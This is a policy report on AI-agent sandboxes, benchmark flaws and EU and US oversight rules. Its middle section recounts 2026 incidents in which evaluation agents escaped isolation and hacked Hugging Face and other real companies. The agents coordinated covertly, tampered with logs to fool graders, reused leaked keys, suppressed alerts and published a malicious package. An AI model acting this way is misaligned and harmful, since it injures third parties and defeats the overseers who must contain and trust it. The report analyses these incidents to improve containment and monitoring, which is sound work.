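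Harms that develop slowly are a different problem because running more short tests doesn't reveal them. Even 300,000 short tests would miss corrupted memory that causes harm only months later. Testers can speed up the test's clock, or start the agent with several months of invented memories, some of them false. They can't speed up changes in people's behavior, so if caseworkers gradually stop checking an agent that is usually right, only long trials and monitoring after release will show it.

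#### Flawed benchmarks

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, was for a time a standard measure of coding agents. Its sponsor, OpenAI, stopped using it in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had examined the problems that models often failed, about 28% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. There was also evidence that models had seen some of the problems and answers in training.

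OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later retracted that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on an audit by AI agents and experienced engineers, that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, while others let incomplete solutions pass. The best model scored 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the model must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones to reach that score, so these faults can affect even high scores.

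*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between whether a task tests the intended ability and whether the grading recognises success. In WebArena, from the example above, some tasks didn't properly test ability because limits on how often agents could contact its websites kept them from solving those tasks. Flaws in the grading of another benchmark, KernelBench, let agents get around its checks. Safety tests can have both kinds of fault.

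The paper offers a checklist for finding such faults, and OpenAI's audit shows how to apply one at scale. AI agents can look for suspicious tasks cheaply, but people should decide which ones are faulty. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, while the AI-assisted review found 200. A public evaluation platform could do this work once and share the corrected tasks with all users.

### What official claims would need

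Authorities and suppliers often describe an agent in a single word. The table lists four common words, what would be needed to justify each, and how much of that a regulatory sandbox could supply if it includes technical tests.

| Claim | Evidence it would need | Can a sandbox supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | A list of possible harms with a tolerable rate for each, enough realistic runs to stay below those rates, and data from everyday use on slow and rare harms | Only in part. It can put an upper bound on common failures of one version, but it is too small and too short for rare or slow harms |
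| "Compliant" | A legal review of every duty that applies, tests of the technical duties, and any conformity assessment that the law requires | Only in part. An authority can explain the law and record what the provider did, but taking part doesn't prove compliance |
| "Secure" | Repeated attacks by skilled people who adapt to this agent, proof that they can find known weaknesses, and limits on what a hijacked agent could do | Only for the attacks tried, and only until attackers find better ones or the agent gets new tools |
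| "Controllable" | Tests showing that permission limits hold, that the stop function works during tasks and software faults, and that human reviewers reject bad requests | Mostly, for one configuration. It can test limits and stop functions directly, but a short trial can't show whether reviewers will stay attentive |

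## What if the test itself causes harm?

Tests of AI agents can harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into the systems of real companies during tests of how well the models could hack. Meta and Google confirmed cases with their own agents, and a British government institute had a similar problem.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and use security flaws. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do.

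Each agent worked in an isolated test environment without direct internet access. But the environments shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could fetch files from outside. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet and used it to leave one another messages.

The agents were looking for a way to cheat. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the 198 tasks that no model has solved make up only 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, partly with login details they had found on the public internet. They ran code on 41 of the site's data-processing workers and copied private data and four private code repositories. They also misused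 an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and someone's account at a service that OpenAI doesn't name.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems prompted the investigation that connected the two events, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July.

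OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI rebuilt the service with new restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

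OpenAI let three outside investigators work at its offices for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that agents coordinated on the message board. According to Greenblatt's short summary (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board, and some tried to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, including by tampering with logs. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators would examine, which excluded the first signs in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July.

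### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth in records the first search had missed.

In all four, Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but the environment, built by an outside testing company, was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic and the company had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed.

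| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Third parties, which Anthropic has notified |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | The company, which lost credentials and user data and had records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python software | 15 systems that installed it, including one at a security company whose database Claude then entered |
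| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped | That company |

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began. It identified the first three cases the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first hadn't noticed anything, although the earliest of these intrusions dated from April. The fourth case dated from January.

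On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so even a perfectly secure sandbox wouldn't have prevented the incident.

### How far this applies to commercial agents

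Most sandboxes for commercial agents don't ask an agent to hack anything. A bank that tests a payment agent gives it ordinary tasks and leaves its safeguards on, and this seems to make a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It later searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from other kinds of tests, and found no other case as severe.

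One purpose of testing is to find dangerous behaviour. If a research model will attack strangers to get a higher score, it is better to learn this while a few employees are using it than after millions of customers have it. The July failure was in containment, and giving up hacking tests would leave developers knowing less about their models.

However, some of OpenAI's first warning signs came from office work. On 8 May an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files it couldn't open, so it tried to break through the package service to get them. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task, but such mistakes are common. In the international joint exercise, for example, one task sent agents to a file that didn't exist. The spreadsheet agent had no commercial safeguards, so a finished product would probably do this far less often. But a platform that runs thousands of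 tests for many firms should expect some broken tasks and some agents that look for a way around them.

A platform could therefore match its precautions to the test. A payment agent that keeps its safeguards on and works only with invented accounts needs much less containment than a model stripped of its safeguards and told to attack.

### What a public platform would need

#### An outside check of the isolation

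OpenAI and Anthropic both thought their test environments were sealed. On a public platform, someone who didn't build the environment should try to get out of it before the first run and after every change. The check must include supporting services, such as OpenAI's package service, because an agent can escape through them. OpenAI is now adding two separately controlled network barriers for risky tests, so that a single mistake doesn't open a path to the internet. It is also developing automated tools that regularly try to break its defences.

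Sharing infrastructure adds a risk that a company testing alone doesn't have. OpenAI's agents ran in separate environments but cooperated through the service they shared. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. On a public platform, the earlier agents might belong to a competitor. The operator should give each participant its own copy of every supporting service and wipe everything between projects.

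Some precautions take little effort. The operator can check that the names of fictional companies don't match real web addresses, which might have spared Opus 4.7's victim. The operator can also have a person confirm that every task is solvable, and can give the agent a way to report that it is stuck and stop.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The operator therefore also has to plan for an agent that escapes.

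#### Rules that don't depend on what the agent believes

Anthropic first said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. In September it concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

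The research model may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran that episode, the model kept attacking in most runs.

Evaluation awareness can make an agent behave better, but these cases suggest that an agent may do more harm if it thinks, or tells itself, that nothing is real. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation could therefore make a leak more dangerous. It is safer to tell the agent which systems it may touch. None of Anthropic's four prompts did this. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to go ahead. Such instructions reduce the risk, but the platform still needs a barrier that works when the agent ignores them.

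#### Someone who can stop the run

The alarm on 27 June worked, but it prevented nothing because the people who investigated it let the run continue. A public platform needs a named person on duty at all hours who can stop any run without the participant's consent and who loses nothing by doing so.

OpenAI's new procedure is a reasonable example to follow. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time, whereas in July the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several parts in under 13 hours.

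The monitor should also judge actions independently of the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

#### Prompt warnings to outsiders

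A company that doesn't know about a break-in can't replace its stolen passwords or warn its customers. The platform should keep full network records, search them after every test, and contact anyone affected as soon as it has good evidence, even if its investigation isn't finished. It should do so whether or not the law also requires a report to an authority. Anthropic notified its first three victims within days of finding the cases, but it didn't run the search until months after some of the intrusions. Routine searches would have shortened that delay.

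### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how securely it tested them. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the state's investigation.

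The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. Bonta wants a judge to impose penalties, order OpenAI to change the practices at issue, and make it give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own October finding that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

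OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with Bonta's office.

The missed alarms support the state's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Other companies' incidents support OpenAI's point that the problem is general, though they don't show that OpenAI took enough care. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report describes an internal alert on 19 July, after which OpenAI contacted Hugging Face.

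Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has ruled on them yet. Even if California wins, the penalties wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, which would presumably have to bring its own claim for any losses.

### The same event in a government-run scheme

If an agent escaped from a public platform, it would be harder to decide who should pay than in OpenAI's case. OpenAI chose the model, removed the safeguards, ran the environment and let the run continue after investigating the alarm. On a public platform, the participant would bring the agent, but the operator might control the barrier and the ability to stop the run.

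Current schemes mostly leave liability with the participant. In an EU sandbox, a provider remains liable for damage to others even if it is protected from fines. A victim could therefore sue a start-up over a leak in an environment that the start-up never controlled. National law would determine whether the victim or the start-up could recover money from the authority. If a state running a test range copied the clause that makes Doctronic cover claims against Utah, the participant might have to pay for the state's own mistake.

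A fairer contract would make the operator responsible for isolation and monitoring, and the participant responsible for describing its agent accurately and following the test plan. The victim shouldn't have to work out which of them failed. The operator could pay first, from insurance or public funds, and then recover the money from the participant if the participant was at fault.

Supervising a test could also make it awkward for a state to enforce the law afterwards. Because California had no part in the test, it can argue that the attack was foreseeable. If state officials had supervised the run, seen the alarm on 27 June and agreed to continue, the same argument would apply to them. One state's approval also could not settle the matter for other states. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 15 states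 jointly demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack.

An authority shouldn't investigate its own platform's failure alone, so it should appoint an outside investigator before the platform opens. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a better model than OpenAI's six-day review. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. A public platform could also let the investigator choose which dates to examine.

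## Do sandboxes achieve what governments claim for them?

Governments claim that sandboxes attract investment, bring products to market faster, improve rules and make products safer. The evidence is strongest for investment, where a study of British finance firms found a marked increase. It is weakest for safety, because evaluators of the British and Norwegian schemes studied funding and learning instead of harm.

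Promoters make much the same claims. CIPL, a think tank that first proposed data protection sandboxes in 2019, also claims in *Learning from Practice* (2025) that sandboxes lower compliance costs. But it concedes that a poorly designed scheme may benefit only a few participants.

### More investment

*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) is a study of the first five groups of firms in the FCA's sandbox, written for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In the two years after entry, firms raised about 15% (roughly $700,000) more capital than firms that had yet to enter. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points; the average chance was 6.1%.

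The FCA selects promising firms, which would probably attract investors even without the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that the FCA admitted later. They also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms of similar age, industry and location that never entered, and found almost the same increase.

This reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. A firm may apply just as its product becomes ready, when investors would have become interested anyway. It may also put off raising money until the FCA admits it. The matching couldn't account for the quality of a firm's product. The FCA doesn't name the firms it rejects, so some of them may be in the comparison group.

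The sample is also small. The FCA admitted 118 firms, but the main analysis covers only 56 because it leaves out large firms and those with incomplete data. The 15% figure is less certain than the finding that firms were more likely to raise money. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether the researchers measured amounts in dollars or thousands of dollars, but they report similar results with other methods.

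Two details suggest that the sandbox itself helped. Smaller and younger firms gained more, and firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, as one would expect if the case officers' advice was useful. This pattern also makes it risky to apply the result to the mostly large firms in the FCA's AI Live Testing.

A regulator could settle the question with a randomized trial. The FCA had 375 applications for those 118 places. If it had chosen firms at random from the applicants that met its standards, and followed both those it admitted and those it turned away, the difference in their outcomes would have shown the sandbox's effect.

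Survival is harder to interpret. By early 2022, 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, against 60% of the matched firms, which never entered the sandbox. The FCA's ability to select stronger firms could explain much of the gap. Survival also matters more to investors than to customers, since a firm with new funding can sell a bad product for years. Cornelli and colleagues couldn't assess the effects on consumers or competition because the scheme was too new.

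### Faster market entry

A financial start-up often needs authorisation before it can sell anything, so a regulator that explains the process early can save it time. Firms told the FCA that having a case officer made authorisation simpler and faster. That is plausible, but these firms had all been admitted to the sandbox, and none could know how long the process would have taken without that help.

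Most AI agents need no such permission, so a sandbox trial would only delay their release unless it settled legal doubts that would otherwise have held the company back.

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, has tried to settle such doubts since it opened an AI sandbox in 2020. It gives free advice for three to six months but can't waive rules, doesn't certify products and has no test platform. The consultants it hired to evaluate the scheme, Stenstadvold, Eriksen and Markussen (2023), report in *Evaluering av Datatilsynets sandkasse for kunstig intelligens* that participants were very satisfied with the legal advice. One participant said that developing a product in a legal grey area would have been very risky without that advice.

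The consultants concluded that participants were unlikely to have gained as much elsewhere. But they relied on documents and 25 interviews, only six of them with participants, and had no comparison group. They didn't examine whether the scheme was worth its cost. They also found that Datatilsynet took too long to approve the final reports, which would have delayed the lessons for other firms.

### Better rules

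Datatilsynet had completed 16 projects by the end of 2024. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) describes how these projects helped Datatilsynet work out what general privacy rules mean for particular AI systems. In one project, it decided that software that tracks pupils' learning lacked a sufficient legal basis for using their data. It advised the developers to use a pending amendment to the Education Act to create one.

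A sandbox can identify a gap in the law, but closing it is harder. The welfare agency NAV wanted to use data on the people it insures to develop a tool for managing sick leave. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV lacked a sufficient legal basis and recommended creating one. Paul and Åm found no sign that anyone had followed up on this recommendation, even though NAV is one of Norway's most influential public bodies.

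The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, wants powers to go beyond its existing sandbox. The ICO (2026) told the government in January that data protection rules currently prevent some real-world tests of emerging technology. In July it concluded that a sandbox with temporary exemptions was feasible but would need an Act of Parliament, according to MLex (2026). Its experience with the existing sandbox has therefore contributed to a proposal for new rules, but no new rules have resulted yet.

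Sandboxes can also improve how other firms apply existing rules, if the lessons reach them. A Datatilsynet official described the aim as "helping many by helping one". Stenstadvold and colleagues found that the authority published a great deal, but experts thought the material mainly reached "the congregation", people who already followed data protection. Some final reports gave developers solid technical lessons, while others were too superficial to use.

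### Safer products

The clearest example of a sandbox that may have prevented harm comes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The university wanted to know whether public bodies could lawfully use Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read all the documents and emails its user can open. Fifteen employees tried it. The project showed that if a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements on health grounds, Copilot would have access to that health information. Copilot could also judge the feelings of people in a meeting. The university decided against full deployment.

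The university might have reached the same decision on its own. Still, the case shows that a sandbox can also be useful by stopping a product, so the number of launches is a poor measure of success.

The ICO's sandbox has changed products too. It had ten participants in its trial phase, according to Research Live's *ICO releases first two regulatory sandbox reports*. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024* covers 14 more, including a police force, a homelessness charity and a group of banks. One participant, Good With, was developing a chatbot to help young adults with their finances. It planned to automatically remove any health details or other unwanted sensitive information that users typed in. The ICO advised the company to tell users in advance what to leave out.

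France's CNIL gave similar advice on France Travail's tool for jobseekers. These precautions are sensible, but showing that they improved safety would require counting how often sensitive information got through before and after they were introduced.

The Norwegian evaluation's eight questions covered the scheme's goals, audiences, communication and perceived benefits, but not whether the products leaked less data or made fewer mistakes. In Singapore, Knovel came closer to measuring such improvements when it retested CDL's repaired assistant, though the retest didn't measure everyday use.

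Authorities could collect better evidence with little effort by asking participants for the same few figures a year after the trial, such as the number of incidents and upheld complaints. They could also offer unsuccessful applicants something in return for the same data. Datatilsynet has no such routine. One official told Paul and Åm, "When we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project."

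### What sandboxes can correct and what they can make worse

In economic terms, a sandbox is worthwhile if it corrects a failure of the market or of government without causing a worse one. Markets fail when, for example, sellers hide faults or outsiders bear the losses from an accident. Governments fail when officials know too little, act too late or serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. A sandbox can help with several of these failures, but it can also make them worse.

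| Failure | How a sandbox can help | How it can make things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know more than buyers and officials | Officials see test records and technical documents | Officials come to depend on the developer's explanations |
| Outsiders bear the cost of accidents | The authority asks for safeguards before release | Official involvement makes a risky product look safe |
| A few large firms dominate | Free advice lowers small firms' legal costs | The firms admitted gain an advantage over those left out |
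| Rules lag behind technology | Officials learn about a product before it is common | New rules suit the few firms that officials have met |

The case for sandboxes is strongest where buyers can't tell a secure agent from an insecure one. These buyers won't pay extra for security, so careful developers lose sales to careless ones. A sandbox can change this only if buyers see the results. If the report stays confidential, as it can in the EU, officials learn something but the market failure remains.

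Sandboxes can do less about accidents that harm outsiders. A developer that doesn't expect to pay for the damage has too little reason to prevent it, and a few months of supervision don't permanently change that. Sandboxes can do least about market power that comes from owning data and computing power, because legal advice doesn't provide either.

### When the government that promotes agents also examines them

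A government that has subsidised an agent has a reason to want it to pass. A failed test makes the grant look like a mistake and an adoption target harder to reach. Even honest officials may choose an easier test, interpret a doubtful result favourably, or delay an embarrassing report. In Beijing, departments that promote agents share responsibility for the agents' safety, and the SANDBOX Act would let a White House office overrule the agencies that know a product's risks.

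Even when a sandbox offers only advice, the regulator can start to see things from a developer's side. Datatilsynet has a reputation for strictness and banned Norway's contact-tracing app in 2020. But in the sandbox, its officials sometimes treated data protection law as an obstacle to innovation, and one described pressing the ministry to change it. Paul and Åm see a role conflict, because Datatilsynet enforces that law. Datatilsynet still applied the law in the sandbox, telling the police college that there was no legal basis for using live chatroom data to train a system for detecting child grooming.

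Defenders of combined schemes can reply that promoters make good examiners. Firms that want support will show promoters their products, the promoters' staff understand the technology, and a scandal would damage the whole programme. The first two points are fair. Datatilsynet's officials believe that companies speak openly about legal problems because they trust the authority. Companies might say much less to an inspector who could fine them.

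The third is weaker. Fear of scandal gives officials more reason to prevent sudden, visible failures, such as an agent that empties bank accounts, than to look for slow or scattered ones, such as a recruitment agent that rejects good candidates. That fear can also make officials reluctant to publish what they find.

Governments can keep most of the advantages of combining promotion with testing and reduce the conflict of interest. The most important step is to give testing to a body with its own head and budget, so that it can't lose money by failing a subsidised product. The promoting department could preserve the testers' access by making grants conditional on cooperation with them. Two offices under the same minister would provide less protection, because the minister may still be judged on adoption.

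Publication also helps. Norway makes openness a condition of entry and publishes its exit reports, including those that find no legal basis for a project. But Paul and Åm warn that the need for trust may tempt officials to tone down criticism in public. A standard count of tests run and tests failed would be harder to tone down than a narrative that officials and participants write together.

Outside testers provide a further check if the testing body chooses and pays them. They need to be involved early, unlike Utah's medical board in the Doctronic case. The testing body should also change firms from time to time, so that no tester comes to depend on that body.

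### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. In a sandbox, this can happen through friendly technical meetings rather than lobbying. If only the developer's engineers understand an agent, officials may gradually adopt the engineers' view of which risks matter.

Stenstadvold and colleagues found that Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, had strong lawyers but limited technical expertise, and that participants supplied the expertise in the most technically advanced projects. They recommended that the agency hire more technologists or bring in outside ones. Sandboxes for AI agents need that expertise, because a lawyer can't tell from a developer's description whether a limit on an agent's payments will hold.

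Selection criteria can also skew which organisations a regulator hears from. Datatilsynet prefers mature projects whose owners can commit staff and time, which favours large organisations. By the end of 2024, nine of its 16 projects explicitly concerned public services, and another four had some public-sector element. Officials hadn't intended this. A regulator that used similar criteria for an AI sandbox in a country with large technology companies might mostly hear from those companies, and then write guidance that suits them.

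### Official approval as marketing

Investors seem to treat entry to a sandbox as a mark of quality. In the FCA's scheme, a test could last six months, but funding rose in the first quarter after entry, so some investors must have put in money before the results were available. They may have valued the supervision or the prospect of authorisation.

Customers could make the same inference, with less justification. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, an overview in The Regulatory Review, reports critics' concern that sandboxes create a false appearance of legitimacy without addressing wider risks. Some private firms in Norway's scheme welcomed the publicity. Datatilsynet states in every exit report that its advice is only guidance, but companies are unlikely to repeat this in their advertisements.

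An authority could require participants to include a fixed statement in any advertisement, giving the version tested, the date, and the fact that entry to the sandbox isn't approval. An honest firm would lose nothing under this rule, and a vague claim to be "government tested" would breach the sandbox's terms.

### Competition to be lenient

The EU's mutual recognition of sandboxes gives firms a reason to choose the most lenient one, and governments that want investment may compete to offer it. US states' waivers create less of this pressure because they don't apply in other states.

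Norway offers some evidence that strict schemes can still attract applicants. Officials from other countries asked why any business would join a sandbox that had no exemptions and published its findings, yet Datatilsynet received 63 applications in its first four rounds. This evidence is weakened by the fact that many participants were Norwegian public bodies, which can't move abroad to find an easier regulator.

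### Limited capacity

Sandboxes are too small to examine more than a tiny share of agents. Norway's sandbox completed about four projects a year. At that rate, a sandbox would need more than a century to examine the 454 models and AI products that developers had registered in Beijing by October 2026.

Running a sandbox can take resources away from enforcement, so it can make some products safer while leaving others with less supervision. Each Norwegian project takes about half of a project manager's time and usually involves two other specialists. In 2023 Datatilsynet had 68 staff, who handled more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. The government gives the sandbox its own funding, but one official said the authority still had to forgo enforcement action to run it.

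Sandboxes are limited by low uptake as well as by money. Applications to the Norwegian scheme fell from 25 in the first round to six in the fourth, which Datatilsynet attributes partly to less advertising. In the UK, the ICO expects only about 36 organisations to use its proposed sandbox with legal exemptions by 2040 (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says*). The ICO still thinks the benefits could be significant, presumably because a few successful products could be valuable.

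Building capacity also takes time. In May 2026, only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working AI sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. Authorities will have to reserve sandbox places for products that raise new questions and handle simpler cases in other ways. The ICO already answers individual questions from innovators within 15 working days, which CIPL describes as quicker and cheaper than a sandbox project.

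## How do sandboxes compare with other ways of overseeing deployed agents?

In a sandbox, regulators examine a few agents closely, mostly before release. Legal duties, audits, technical controls and liability apply to many more agents, and most of these measures continue to apply after release. But they seldom involve an official watching the agent work, so they rely heavily on the firm's own records.

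Ways of overseeing deployed agents differ in who acts, when they act, what evidence they use, what powers they have, and which agents they don't cover. In an EU sandbox, an authority works with a firm that has volunteered, before its agent is released. The authority relies on evidence from a supervised trial, which it can stop. Nearly all agents fall outside the sandbox because their makers don't apply.

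Suppose the benefits agent from the earlier example, which approves grants of up to 200 euros for a city, has passed its tests and now pays residents. The city is in the EU and bought the agent from a supplier.

### The EU's duties on agents in use

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system covers them because it allows for "varying levels of autonomy". The duties that apply to an agent depend mainly on its intended purpose. The benefits agent is very probably high-risk, because Annex III lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. A coding or shopping agent normally isn't. A provider can also conclude that a system on the list isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting claims into folders. This exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles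 people.

The supplier, as provider, must make it possible for people to oversee a high-risk agent. Article 14 requires interface tools that let a person understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and review data on how the system performs after release, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

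The city also has duties as the deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to intervene, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. This may be the Act's most useful duty for agents, since the city will usually see a failure first. But the city will seldom find a reason to suspend the agent if it never rechecks the agent's decisions.

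Providers must report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The Act defines these as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition suits physical machines better than agents that do office work. If the benefits agent wrongly paid 190 euros to each of 50 households, the city would lose 9,500 euros, which probably isn't serious harm to property. If the agent sent claims from one neighbourhood to caseworkers far more often than claims from elsewhere, and those families waited weeks longer as a result, that might breach discrimination law. The city would have to compare neighbourhoods to detect the pattern.

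Many of these duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed only some duties and kept the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
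| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission can also fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans from the Omnibus, and marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

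The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards that providers can follow to show compliance, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, explains that the delay did not extend to systems that interact directly with people. In December 2026 the city therefore has to help its staff understand AI, and the agent must not pass for a human caseworker. The AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to report serious incidents involving the agent.

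#### Whether a general-purpose agent is high-risk

The Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, as shown by the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. This works well for a product such as Savos, which exists to recruit people. But the rule can be read in two ways for a general-purpose agent, such as an office agent that can both book flights and rank job applicants.

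On the narrow reading, the agent is high-risk only if its provider presents it for a high-risk use. The Act already makes a customer the provider if the customer uses such an agent to rank applicants, and a developer can't realistically assess every job customers might give an agent.

On the broad reading, a developer that advertises an agent for all office work also intends it for recruitment, because offices hire people. But the developer can easily shift its duties by forbidding recruitment in its terms. The duties then fall on a small personnel department that uses the agent to recruit anyway. That department may not realise it has become a provider, and couldn't carry out a conformity assessment even if it did.

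The wording favours the narrow reading, but the practical objection to it is serious. A sensible compromise would be to give weight to an exclusion only if the developer also tries to enforce it, for example by having the agent decline to score CVs. Article 6 requires the Commission to provide guidelines with practical examples, which can narrow the dispute, though only courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

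California has avoided part of this problem by regulating a decision instead of a product. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", aims to stop employers from relying solely on automated systems when they discipline or dismiss staff. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Such a rule applies in much the same way whether the employer used a specialist product or a general-purpose agent. Business groups said the bill's definitions were too broad to follow. Employers also still have to know when an agent's recommendation has in effect become the decision.

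#### Duties on the underlying model

Agents outside the high-risk list still run on models that the Act regulates. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and tell companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless they are among the most capable, those with "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and the tools it can use when deciding whether it belongs in this group, so the rules address agents indirectly.

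Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter focuses on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The break-in at Hugging Face involved two of them. A model that is slightly too likely to accept a forged heating bill as real involves none, so a developer could comply fully with the code and still sell a model that makes the city's agent worse.

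The AI Office enforces these duties, and the Omnibus expanded its enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Because the office can question the maker of a model, it can affect thousands of agents at once, which no sandbox can do.

### California's SB 53 and independent evaluation

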